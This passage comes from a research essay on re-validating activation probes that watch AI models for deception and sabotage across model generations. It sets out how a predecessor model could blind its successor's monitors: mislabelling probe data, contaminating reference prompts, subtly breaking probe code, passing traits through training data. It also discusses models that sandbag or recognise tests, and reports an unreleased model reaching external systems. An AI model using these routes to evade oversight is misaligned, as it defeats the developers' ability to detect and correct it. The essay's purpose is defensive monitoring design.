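If B and H are equal and the risk of getting caught is negligible, p has to exceed one half. p is probably highest for a lightly fine-tuned successor, which inherits most of its predecessor's weights, and lower for one trained from scratch.

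The predecessor could raise p by trying to give the successor its own aims. That would require making a new model reliably adopt its maker's aims, a problem the predecessor's developers haven't solved. If the predecessor failed, it might have disabled the monitoring of a model whose aims conflict with its own.

However, a model that objects to monitoring in general might assign little weight to H, and so help almost any successor. A model could also protect its successors out of a habit learned in training, without calculating anything. Uncertainty about the successor's aims weakens a model's motive to help it, but a developer shouldn't rely on that uncertainty as a safeguard.

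### Must a successor represent its plan?

A common reply to the whole argument is that a successor can't completely conceal a plan it acts on. It has to represent the plan somewhere, and researchers who read its activations should be able to find it.

Part of this reply is correct. In an ordinary transformer, the probabilities of the next token depend on the activations h₁, …, h_n that one layer holds for all n tokens so far:

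output = g(h₁, …, h_n)

Here g stands for all the later layers. If a model is likely to sabotage in one situation and not in another, its outputs differ, so at least one activation in each layer must differ too. The model could avoid this only by carrying the plan outside the network, for example in written notes, and even then it would have to process the notes before acting on them.

But activations differ between situations anyway, because the model is reading different text. A detector needs a difference that correlates with sabotage across many situations. In principle, a detector can always run the remaining layers and judge the resulting action, but a simpler one may not exist. The reply therefore leaves three questions open.

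The difference may not be linear, as in the toy network whose hidden feature only a nonlinear probe could recover. There is some reason to expect linear signals in real models, since each layer applies linear maps to the residual stream before anything nonlinear. But this only makes linear signals easier for later layers to use, and the network could still encode the difference nonlinearly.

The probe may also read from the wrong layer or token position. A network can have all the information it needs for a decision by layer 15 but not compute the decision until layer 25. A probe at layer 15 would have to compute the decision itself. The same problem arises if the probe reads the end of the prompt but the model doesn't decide to sabotage until halfway through its answer.

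Finally, the probe's training examples may not cover the successor's sabotage. Suppose honest answers have activations around (−2, 0) and instructed lies around (2, 0), so the probe has w = (1, 0). If the successor's sabotage produces activations around (−2, 5), the probe gives it a score of −2, the same as a typical honest answer, even though its activations are further from those of honest answers than the lies' are. The signal is linear and at the right layer, so a probe trained on a few examples of this sabotage would detect it.

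Training could also leave a successor with a habit of doing careless work on certain kinds of safety research, without any internal representation of an aim or of deception. A deception probe would then have nothing to detect, although the damage could be the same as from planned sabotage.

Perfect concealment is implausible because the later layers have to be able to recover whatever the model acts on. Developers therefore have reason to use nonlinear probes, several layers and varied examples, but a particular linear probe might still not fire.

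### Misleading the probe instead of changing the successor

A predecessor could avoid most of these difficulties by interfering with the probe instead of the successor. Each new probe needs labels, reference prompts and software, and developers increasingly have models label data and write code. If the predecessor does this work and has a motive to sabotage it, it can do so without predicting the successor's activations or making a hidden change survive training.

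Labels matter most because they determine what the probe learns to detect. If the labeller marks one kind of sabotage as honest work, the refitted probe learns to give it a low score, yet still performs very well on a test that uses the same labels. The developer might not suspect anything, because a high AUROC shows only that the probe's scores match the labels.

Reference prompts determine the threshold. Shire and Kim found that when 1% of a 1,000-prompt reference set was contaminated, the re-set threshold detected at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. They assumed an attacker could write to the set but did not show that anyone can, so the seriousness of this risk depends on the developer's access controls.

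Code is the hardest of the three to judge, because a harmful change can look like an ordinary mistake. A program that reads the wrong layer or drops part of a transcript weakens the probe whether or not anyone meant it to, so the developer needs a test with known answers to catch the error.

This indirect route seems more plausible than engineering the successor's activations, because it depends on fewer conditions and takes less skill. It is also easier to block.

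### Separate custody

The most useful defence is to separate training the successor from checking it. A model that writes the successor's training data should have no write access to the probe's labels, reference prompts, code or stored results. Its read access should be restricted too, since a model that has seen the secret test examples may be able to prepare its successor for them.

A developer can also record a cryptographic hash of a reference set when people first approve it. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file is changed, so it reveals tampering after approval but not prompts that were bad from the start. A set collected before the predecessor existed avoids that problem, but becomes less useful as successors take on new kinds of work. The developer therefore needs both a locked archive and a trusted way to add prompts.

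Small samples are a poor check on additions. If 10 of 1,000 reference prompts are bad, someone who reads 100 at random has about a 35% chance of finding none of them. Reading all 1,000 at a minute each takes about 17 hours, which is a reasonable amount of time to spend on a set that controls the alarm. A person can recognise a harmful request by reading it, but a long research transcript with subtle sabotage would take far longer to check, and the reader could still miss the sabotage.

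Custody of the successor's training data is harder because there is so much of it. Because of subliminal learning, a content filter can't establish that data is free of the traits of the model that wrote it. Having a model from another lineage write the data should usually weaken the transfer of traits, but Tang and colleagues' results show that it may not eliminate it. Using several sources may also help. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* cites a method that compares several datasets for the same task. The method can keep a trait out of the student's behaviour if only a minority of the datasets carry it.

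Researchers are also developing ways to inspect the training itself. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* uses the base model's directions for individual words to identify acquired traits from a student's adapter weights, without the training data. Hadley and Gultepe could detect a teacher's trait before any training, from the gradients that the teacher's data produced, but only when a vector had been added to the teacher's activations. Neither study shows that its method can find an aim that no single word describes.

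### Trusted labels and independent refits

Labels should come from people, from a trusted model, or from the way the examples were made, as when a shortcut is planted or a model is instructed to lie. A trusted model can label other examples if the evidence is clear enough, but models judged trustworthy are often weaker than the ones they check and may miss sophisticated sabotage.

Two teams can then refit the probe separately, each with its own examples, code, layers and type of probe. If an untrusted model has corrupted one team's labels or software, the two probes should disagree on some transcripts, which the teams can investigate. Suppose each probe misses 10% of sabotage. If their errors are independent, both probes miss only 1% of it, but if they share labels or a blind spot, both could miss as much as 10%.

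Having two teams refit the probes independently protects much better against a corrupted probe than against a successor that conceals its own activity, because both teams read the same activations. Using different layers and nonlinear probes reduces this overlap but can't remove it.

### Limits on what the predecessor knows

A model can't easily target a probe if it doesn't know which layer the probe reads, its weights, its training examples or the scores of earlier candidates. Developers can keep these details out of the model's prompts, code repositories and training data. They can also choose the layer and the examples after the successor's training has finished, so the predecessor can't know those choices while it is working.

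If AI systems do much of the research, keeping probes secret from them means that people or trusted models have to do the debugging. Maintaining probes is a small part of building a model, so it is one of the easier tasks to withhold. Developers can't withhold the general methods, because researchers publish how to build probes and how models have evaded them, and those papers are likely to be in the training data of both the predecessor and the successor.

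## What must be checked before a probe is trusted on a new model?

Nobody has published a test of a complete procedure for approving a probe on a successor model, but several studies support parts of one. Shire and Kim recommend remeasuring the false-alarm rate after every update, as does the unpublished study of OLMo-3 and Apertus checkpoints that they summarise. Duan recommends rechecking probes after any training that changes the weights, with cheap spot checks after quantisation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tests behaviour rather than probes, but it borrows two useful rules from laboratory measurement: an instrument should read zero when nothing has changed, and it should respond to changes of known size.

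The table combines this work into five steps. The combination and order are a proposal, and the last column lists what the published evidence does not settle.

| Step | Reason for it | Published support | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the weights, tokeniser, prompt format and activation capture | A software fault can look like drift | Shire and Kim's hardware and adapter controls | Faults in a developer's own software |
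| Count false alarms on trusted benign prompts | The threshold can fail while the ranking survives | Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons | Sabotage probes on research agents |
| Measure detection in each category on a secret canary set | An average can hide one blinded category | Shire and Kim's attack on one 7-billion-parameter model | An attacker who adapts to the canary set |
| Compare frozen, repaired and refitted probes with a text-only classifier | The pattern of results suggests what went wrong | Duan's refits, Sandoval and Topcu's text control | Using the pattern as a diagnosis |
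| Test on model organisms built from the new weights | They supply misbehaviour that the successor's own network produced | Kaplan's changes of known size | The same method applied to probes |

People or trusted models should carry out all five steps, for the reasons of custody given earlier.

### Confirm the set-up

The developer first runs the old model on stored prompts in the current software and compares the probe's scores with those recorded when the probe was approved. The weights are the same, so any difference must come from the software, the hardware or the prompt format. The developer also confirms that the successor being tested is the exact version that will be deployed, including any quantisation or adapter.

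Shire and Kim ran two controls of this kind. They attached an untrained adapter, which should change nothing, and the activations matched the original's bit for bit at all 17 layers they read. They also ran one model on two types of GPU. The activations matched exactly at only one of the 17 layers and failed the tolerance they had set in advance, yet the average false-alarm rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value at every layer. A tolerance on the probe's alarm rate is therefore more useful than one on raw activations, which would have triggered a needless warning here.

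A model update can change the prompt format without anyone deciding to change it. In three of Shire and Kim's updates, the format changed along with the weights. Llama-3.1's chat format adds a default system message, Qwen2.5's has a different one from Qwen2's, and OLMo-2 went from raw text to a chat format. After these updates, the probes flagged 5.2, 2.4 and 10.4 times as many of the harmless XSTest prompts as before. In four later post-training steps that kept the same format, the ratio stayed between 1.0 and 1.14. The format can't be the only cause, since the Phi update described earlier more than doubled the rate without a format change. Shire and Kim could not separate the effect of the format from that of the weights, but a developer can by running the successor with both the old format and the new one.

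### Count false alarms on trusted prompts

Next, the developer runs trusted benign prompts through the successor and counts how many reach the threshold. The estimated-rate check described earlier is an alternative when there are few prompts. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the standard error of a count on n independent prompts is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At a rate of 1%, the standard error is 0.31 percentage points on 1,000 prompts and 0.14 points on 5,000. A probe with a true rate of 1% will usually measure between 0.4% and 1.6% on the smaller set and between 0.7% and 1.3% on the larger one. Both sets are big enough to detect a doubling of the rate. A rise from 1% to 1.3% is about one standard error on 1,000 prompts, so a test on the smaller set would often miss it.

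These numbers apply to each kind of prompt separately. If only 100 of the 1,000 prompts concern legitimate security work, a 1% rate means one expected false alarm among them, which is too few to estimate the rate for that kind of work reliably. If the developer resets the threshold, they have to count false alarms on prompts that weren't used to set it, because the prompts used to set it will match the target rate automatically.

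### Measure detection in each category

A canary set consists of labelled positive examples that the developer keeps secret and uses only for testing. Shire and Kim's attack shows why the developer should check the probe's results on each category of harm separately. They fine-tuned a Mistral chat model to lower the probe's scores for one category, while a penalty kept the model close to an ordinary update. They made 30 models this way, across three categories, two attack strengths and five random seeds. In all 30, the probe's overall AUROC fell by less than 0.05 and its overall false-alarm rate stayed within a factor of 1.5 of the clean update's.

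Shire and Kim counted a category as blinded if detection in it fell by at least 10 percentage points at both the old threshold and a reset one. Three of the five stronger attacks blinded one category without triggering the AUROC rule or the estimated-rate check. The canary set held 47 to 99 harmful prompts per category, and the canary test used the largest fall in detection among the three categories. It flagged all eight blinded cases among the stronger attacks, including the three that the other two checks missed. It raised no false alarms in 603 tests on clean updates, but Shire and Kim had chosen its alarm level to guarantee that. They designed the test after seeing the attack's results, and no attacker tried to evade it.

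The canary set revealed losses more reliably than it measured their size. Its estimate came within a factor of 1.5 of the real loss in only five of nine cases. Sampling error may explain much of the inaccuracy. With 47 prompts and a detection rate of 80%, the standard error is about 6 points, so a fall of 10 points is hard to measure.

A developer needs at least 29 canaries to conclude with 95% confidence that a probe's true-positive rate exceeds 90%, and the probe must detect all of them. A probe that detects 90% of positives has a 0.9²⁹ = 4.7% probability of doing so. The same conclusion requires 46 canaries if the probe misses one and 61 if it misses two.

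A rule that allows no misses also rejects many good probes. The table gives the chance of passing three different rules.

| Rule | Probe that detects 90% | Probe that detects 95% | Probe that detects 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 of 29 | 4.7% | 23% | 56% |
| At least 45 of 46 | 4.8% | 32% | 77% |
| At least 96 of 100 | 2.4% | 44% | 95% |

With 100 canaries, the developer rarely approves a bad probe or rejects a very good one, but this calculation assumes the examples are independent. Kaplan writes six paraphrases of each test question and counts the question, not the paraphrase, as the independent unit. By the same reasoning, 30 rewordings of five acts of sabotage provide little more evidence than the five acts.

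Restricting access to the canary file does not keep the canaries secret if they come from a public dataset or are already in the successor's training data. Before one of their fine-tuning runs, Shire and Kim removed 7,598 conversations whose prompt exactly matched a test item. They searched only the prompt field, so in the longest run 763 distinct test items still reached the model in other parts of the conversations. A developer should search the full text, though this could still miss paraphrases.

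### Compare the probes with each other and with a text classifier

The developer then runs four detectors on the canary set: the frozen probe, a repaired version of it, a refitted probe, and a classifier that sees only the text. The developer sets each detector's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate, since a detector that raises more alarms will catch more. The table gives plausible interpretations of the results.

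| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The frozen and refitted probes both work | The update did little damage | Keep the old probe, with a new threshold if necessary |
| The frozen probe fails and the refitted one works | The relevant direction moved | Continue testing the refitted or repaired probe |
| The frozen probe works and the refitted one fails | The refit learned a different property | Examine its labels and training examples |
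| All the probes fail but the text classifier works | A software fault, the wrong layer or position, or a signal that linear probes can't read | Check the capture again, then try other layers, positions and nonlinear probes |
| The text classifier does as well as any probe | The wording gives the examples away | Find harder examples, especially for sabotage |

The third pattern occurred in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, where a probe refitted for a changed prompt scored perfectly on familiar examples and failed on others. The last pattern is common for harmful requests, which simple word counts often detect well. It need not disqualify a probe for such requests if the probe takes little compute, but it is a bad sign for a sabotage probe, because a capable model would avoid wording that gives its sabotage away.

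The comparison can also favour the probe, as it did when Sandoval and Topcu looked for unsafe content that a safety classifier had missed. A probe that read the classifier's activations caught 9 to 49 percentage points more of this content than one that read only its confidence score. In that case, the activations held information that was in neither the words nor the confidence score.

### Test on model organisms

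Canaries written by people or older models test the probe only on misbehaviour described in the successor's input, so the last step is to test the probe on copies of the successor trained to misbehave.

Kaplan's experiment suggests how to design these copies. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. The models trained only on correct advice were the control, since they had the same kind of fine-tuning without the harmful advice. He also compared two independent samples from the same model, and the difference was zero, as it should be.

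For a sabotage probe, the developer could train several copies of the successor on different proportions of sabotage, plus one on similar but honest work. The probe should score each copy's sabotage above its honest work, and it should not flag the honest copy. The smallest proportion at which the probe detects sabotage measures its sensitivity. If that proportion rises from one generation to the next, the probe has become less sensitive, even if it still detects the copies trained on the most sabotage.

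The copies need to run in every mode the developer plans to use. Qwen can reason step by step before it answers, and with reasoning on, which is the default, its answers showed almost no change until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, its answers changed steadily as the share rose. Readings of its internal activations also rose steadily, so in this case white-box monitoring detected a change that the model's answers in the default mode did not show. The copies should also be run as agents, in addition to answering questions. Kaplan cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose model looked well behaved in chat after further safety training but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

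Passing this test shows that the probe can detect at least one kind of misbehaviour in the new model, but it may not detect a tendency that the model develops by itself.

### How small errors add up

Suppose ten successive updates each break a probe, and each time the developer has a 5% chance of wrongly passing it. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If each update has only a 50% chance of breaking the probe, the chance falls to 22%. To keep the total at 5% even if every update breaks the probe, the developer would need an error rate of about 0.5% per check, which means requiring 51 detections out of 51 instead of 29 out of 29.

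The errors may not be independent, because a developer who reuses the same canaries omits the same cases each time. If the set contains no example of a subtle change to an experiment's random seed, the developer won't learn whether the probe detects such changes in any generation. Adding more examples of the kinds already in the set reduces sampling error but doesn't test the missing cases.

In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) argues that no classifier can reliably approve changes to a self-improving system indefinitely. His theorem covers cases where safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features the classifier uses. If the error rate falls fast enough to keep the total risk finite, the expected number of safe changes accepted is also finite. In a 500-step test on a controller with 240 parameters, a fixed classifier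 wrongly accepted changes 37% of the time, while a continually retrained one ended up rejecting every change.

These systems were tiny, and the theorem assumes that the evidence about each change never improves. A developer can collect more canaries for each generation, which makes good probes easier to tell from bad ones. So the result doesn't show that probe checks are futile, but it does suggest that a developer who accepts the same risk of a wrong approval in every generation should expect one eventually.

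Even an accurate check can miss gradual drift if it compares each model only with its predecessor. If each update multiplies the false-alarm rate by 1.3 and the developer raises a warning only when the rate doubles between updates, there will be no warning, even though the rate more than doubles after three updates.

| Generation | Compared with its predecessor | Compared with the first model |
|---|---|---|
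| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.2 (warning) |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.9 (warning) |
| 5 | 1.3 | 3.7 (warning) |

Comparing each model with its predecessor never triggers a warning, even though the false-alarm rate has risen 3.7-fold. Comparing each model with the first approved model triggers one at the third generation. The developer should therefore keep the first approved model's results as a fixed reference, along with the prompts and canaries that produced them. Resetting the threshold for each new model stops false alarms from building up, but it doesn't protect detection. If each successor is allowed to detect five percentage points less than its predecessor, detection can fall by 25 points in five generations.

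In simulations, Sandoval and Topcu saw that updating the reference can hide later changes in traffic. They ran five sequences, introducing one new category of harmful content after another. After each successful repair, they added the category they had just dealt with to the reference for normal traffic. Two of the five sequences ended when a new category set off no alarm, because the reference already contained so much harmful material that the counts they monitored didn't change. They collected no labels without an alarm, so they could not tell whether the missed content had done damage. The model stayed the same in these simulations, but a reference updated with each new model could hide drift in the same way.

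A fixed reference becomes less representative as successors take on new work, so the developer needs both comparisons.

### Acceptance rules and escalation

Sandoval and Topcu's repair loop has the most fully specified acceptance rule. They accepted an updated probe if, compared with before the traffic changed, its detection rate for unsafe content fell by at most five percentage points and the rate at which it blocked harmless content rose by at most five. If no probe met this standard after four rounds of labelling, the last resort was to fine-tune the safety classifier itself.

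The tolerance was about as large as the measurement error. With 300 test items, the detection rate had a standard error of three to seven points. If the errors are roughly normal, an update that lost 10 points would still have a 5% to 24% chance of passing, and each repeated attempt would give it another chance to pass by luck. In one case, a larger test set reversed the verdict.

For a successor, the developer should fix the limits before seeing any results. A reasonable rule might require a false-alarm rate between half and twice the target, at least 96 detections out of 100 in every category, and no large loss compared with either the predecessor or the first model. These limits are only illustrations, as no study has established the right ones. If the probe fails, the developer first tries a new threshold, which takes the least work, and then realignment or a refit. Each attempt should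 be tested on fresh canaries. Four attempts with 100 canaries each would use 400 per category, which is manageable for harmful requests but probably not for sabotage.

Sandoval and Topcu's last resort, fine-tuning the model itself, does not suit this situation. Their fine-tuned safety classifier detected about six points more unsafe content, but it blocked too much harmless content in four of five runs until they also refitted the probe. That classifier was itself the monitor, whereas changing a successor until its probe works would train the monitored model on the probe's verdict, with all the problems described earlier. If no repair works, the developer should stop relying on the probe and either restrict the successor or keep it out of service.

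### Which probes to check first

A developer with many probes may not be able to test them all at once. Duan built a predictor that estimates how much AUROC a probe will lose before the probe is run on the updated model. The predictor uses the type of update, the property monitored, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and measurements of how the old model's activations separate the two classes.

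Simple averages of past damage predict probe damage fairly well, because fine-tuning does more damage than quantisation and some properties are more fragile than others. Duan therefore compared the predictor with the best of eight lookup tables of these averages. The results table shows how well each method ranked probes by damage, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation.

| Left out of the training data | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
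|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One monitored property | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Duan set a minimum improvement of 0.05 before the test. The predictor met it in every case except the unseen model, which is the closest case to a new generation. The result for that case also comes from only two models. When Duan ranked the probes by predicted risk and rechecked the top 30%, the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the badly damaged probes than the alternatives did.

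The predictor estimates the drop in a probe's AUROC, so it would not detect a probe that still ranks examples well but whose threshold no longer works. Duan describes the predictor's role as "triage, not certification". A probe with low predicted risk can be tested later, but it still has to be tested.

A probe that failed on the last successor should be among the first that the developer checks on the next one. Duan trained the QLoRA updates separately from the ordinary adapters, yet of all the probes that either kind of update damaged badly, about three quarters were damaged by both.

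### Monitoring in the meantime

Until the tests are finished, an alarm from the old probe may still be worth investigating, but the absence of an alarm is not evidence that the successor is safe. The developer needs other safeguards from the moment the successor starts to act, which may be during training if training involves using tools.

Text monitors can fill part of the gap because, as Duan notes, they are easier to reuse across models. If a text monitor adds 25% to running costs, as in the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, using it for only the first two weeks of a model's six-month life adds about 2% to running costs over that life. But a text monitor can't read activations, so it may miss what the developer wanted the probe to detect.

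Restricting the successor limits the damage from anything the monitors miss. The developer can run it without network access, require a person to approve its code, and keep it from writing data or code for the next generation. The predecessor, whose probes have already passed, can continue that work in the meantime. OpenAI has taken similar steps for a different reason. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), it tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems in August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a test. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

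### What a passed check cannot show

A successor may be capable of sabotage that no test has provoked. If it completes 10,000 test tasks without sabotaging any, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the sabotage rate on such tasks is below about 3 in 10,000. If the developer's agents complete 20,000 tasks a day, that still allows up to six acts of sabotage daily. Because the tests produced no sabotage, the developer also has no natural examples on which to test the probe.

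Even this limit holds only if the successor behaves the same way in tests as in real work. Nguyen and colleagues' probe classed most prompts in three of four deception datasets as tests. They noticed that such prompts often had more structure and formatting than real ones. A developer can reduce these clues by building canaries from real research logs. A similar probe fitted to the successor would show whether the successor represents the canaries and ordinary work differently, but that probe also needs validation.

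Researchers have had mixed results when changing a model's activations so that it no longer represents a test as a test. Nguyen and colleagues told a model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which reduced its accuracy from 59% to 16%. Steering it along their probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a sentence to the prompt about being in deployment recovered 83%. Kaplan cites a more successful case, in which Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. In both cases, researchers had made the model underperform or change its behaviour.

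A model's recognising a test doesn't always change the result. In Kaplan's experiment, the questions that looked most like tests revealed as much change as the others. He also cites a study of reasoning models in which the models' saying they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. But the problem already affects real assessments. According to Kaplan, Anthropic has reported that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

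If the successor recognizes that it is being tested, the effect differs across the five steps. The developer can still read its activations on a canary, although those activations may partly reflect that recognition. Recognition matters more in steps where the successor has to choose whether to misbehave.

### What developers say about their practice

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), by Kramár and colleagues, credits a team at Google with adding probes to production deployments of the company's Gemini models. According to Shire and Kim, the paper's findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. These probes are meant to detect misuse by people, not sabotage by the model. Shire and Kim also report that the paper's tests apply a single threshold chosen on validation data. With such a threshold, it would be especially important to count false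 alarms again after each update.

For research agents, it matters whether a developer's safety rules cover models used only internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal deployments, for risks from circumventing oversight. An agent that helps build its successor could therefore fall within the framework without ever being released. However, being covered by the framework is not evidence that anyone has retested a particular probe after a particular update.

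Routine retesting has a precedent in computer security. Shire and Kim cite Berlin, who observes that retraining a security detector changes its scores. At every release, Berlin recalibrates the new detector's scores on benign examples so that any given threshold produces the same false-alarm rate as it did in the previous version.
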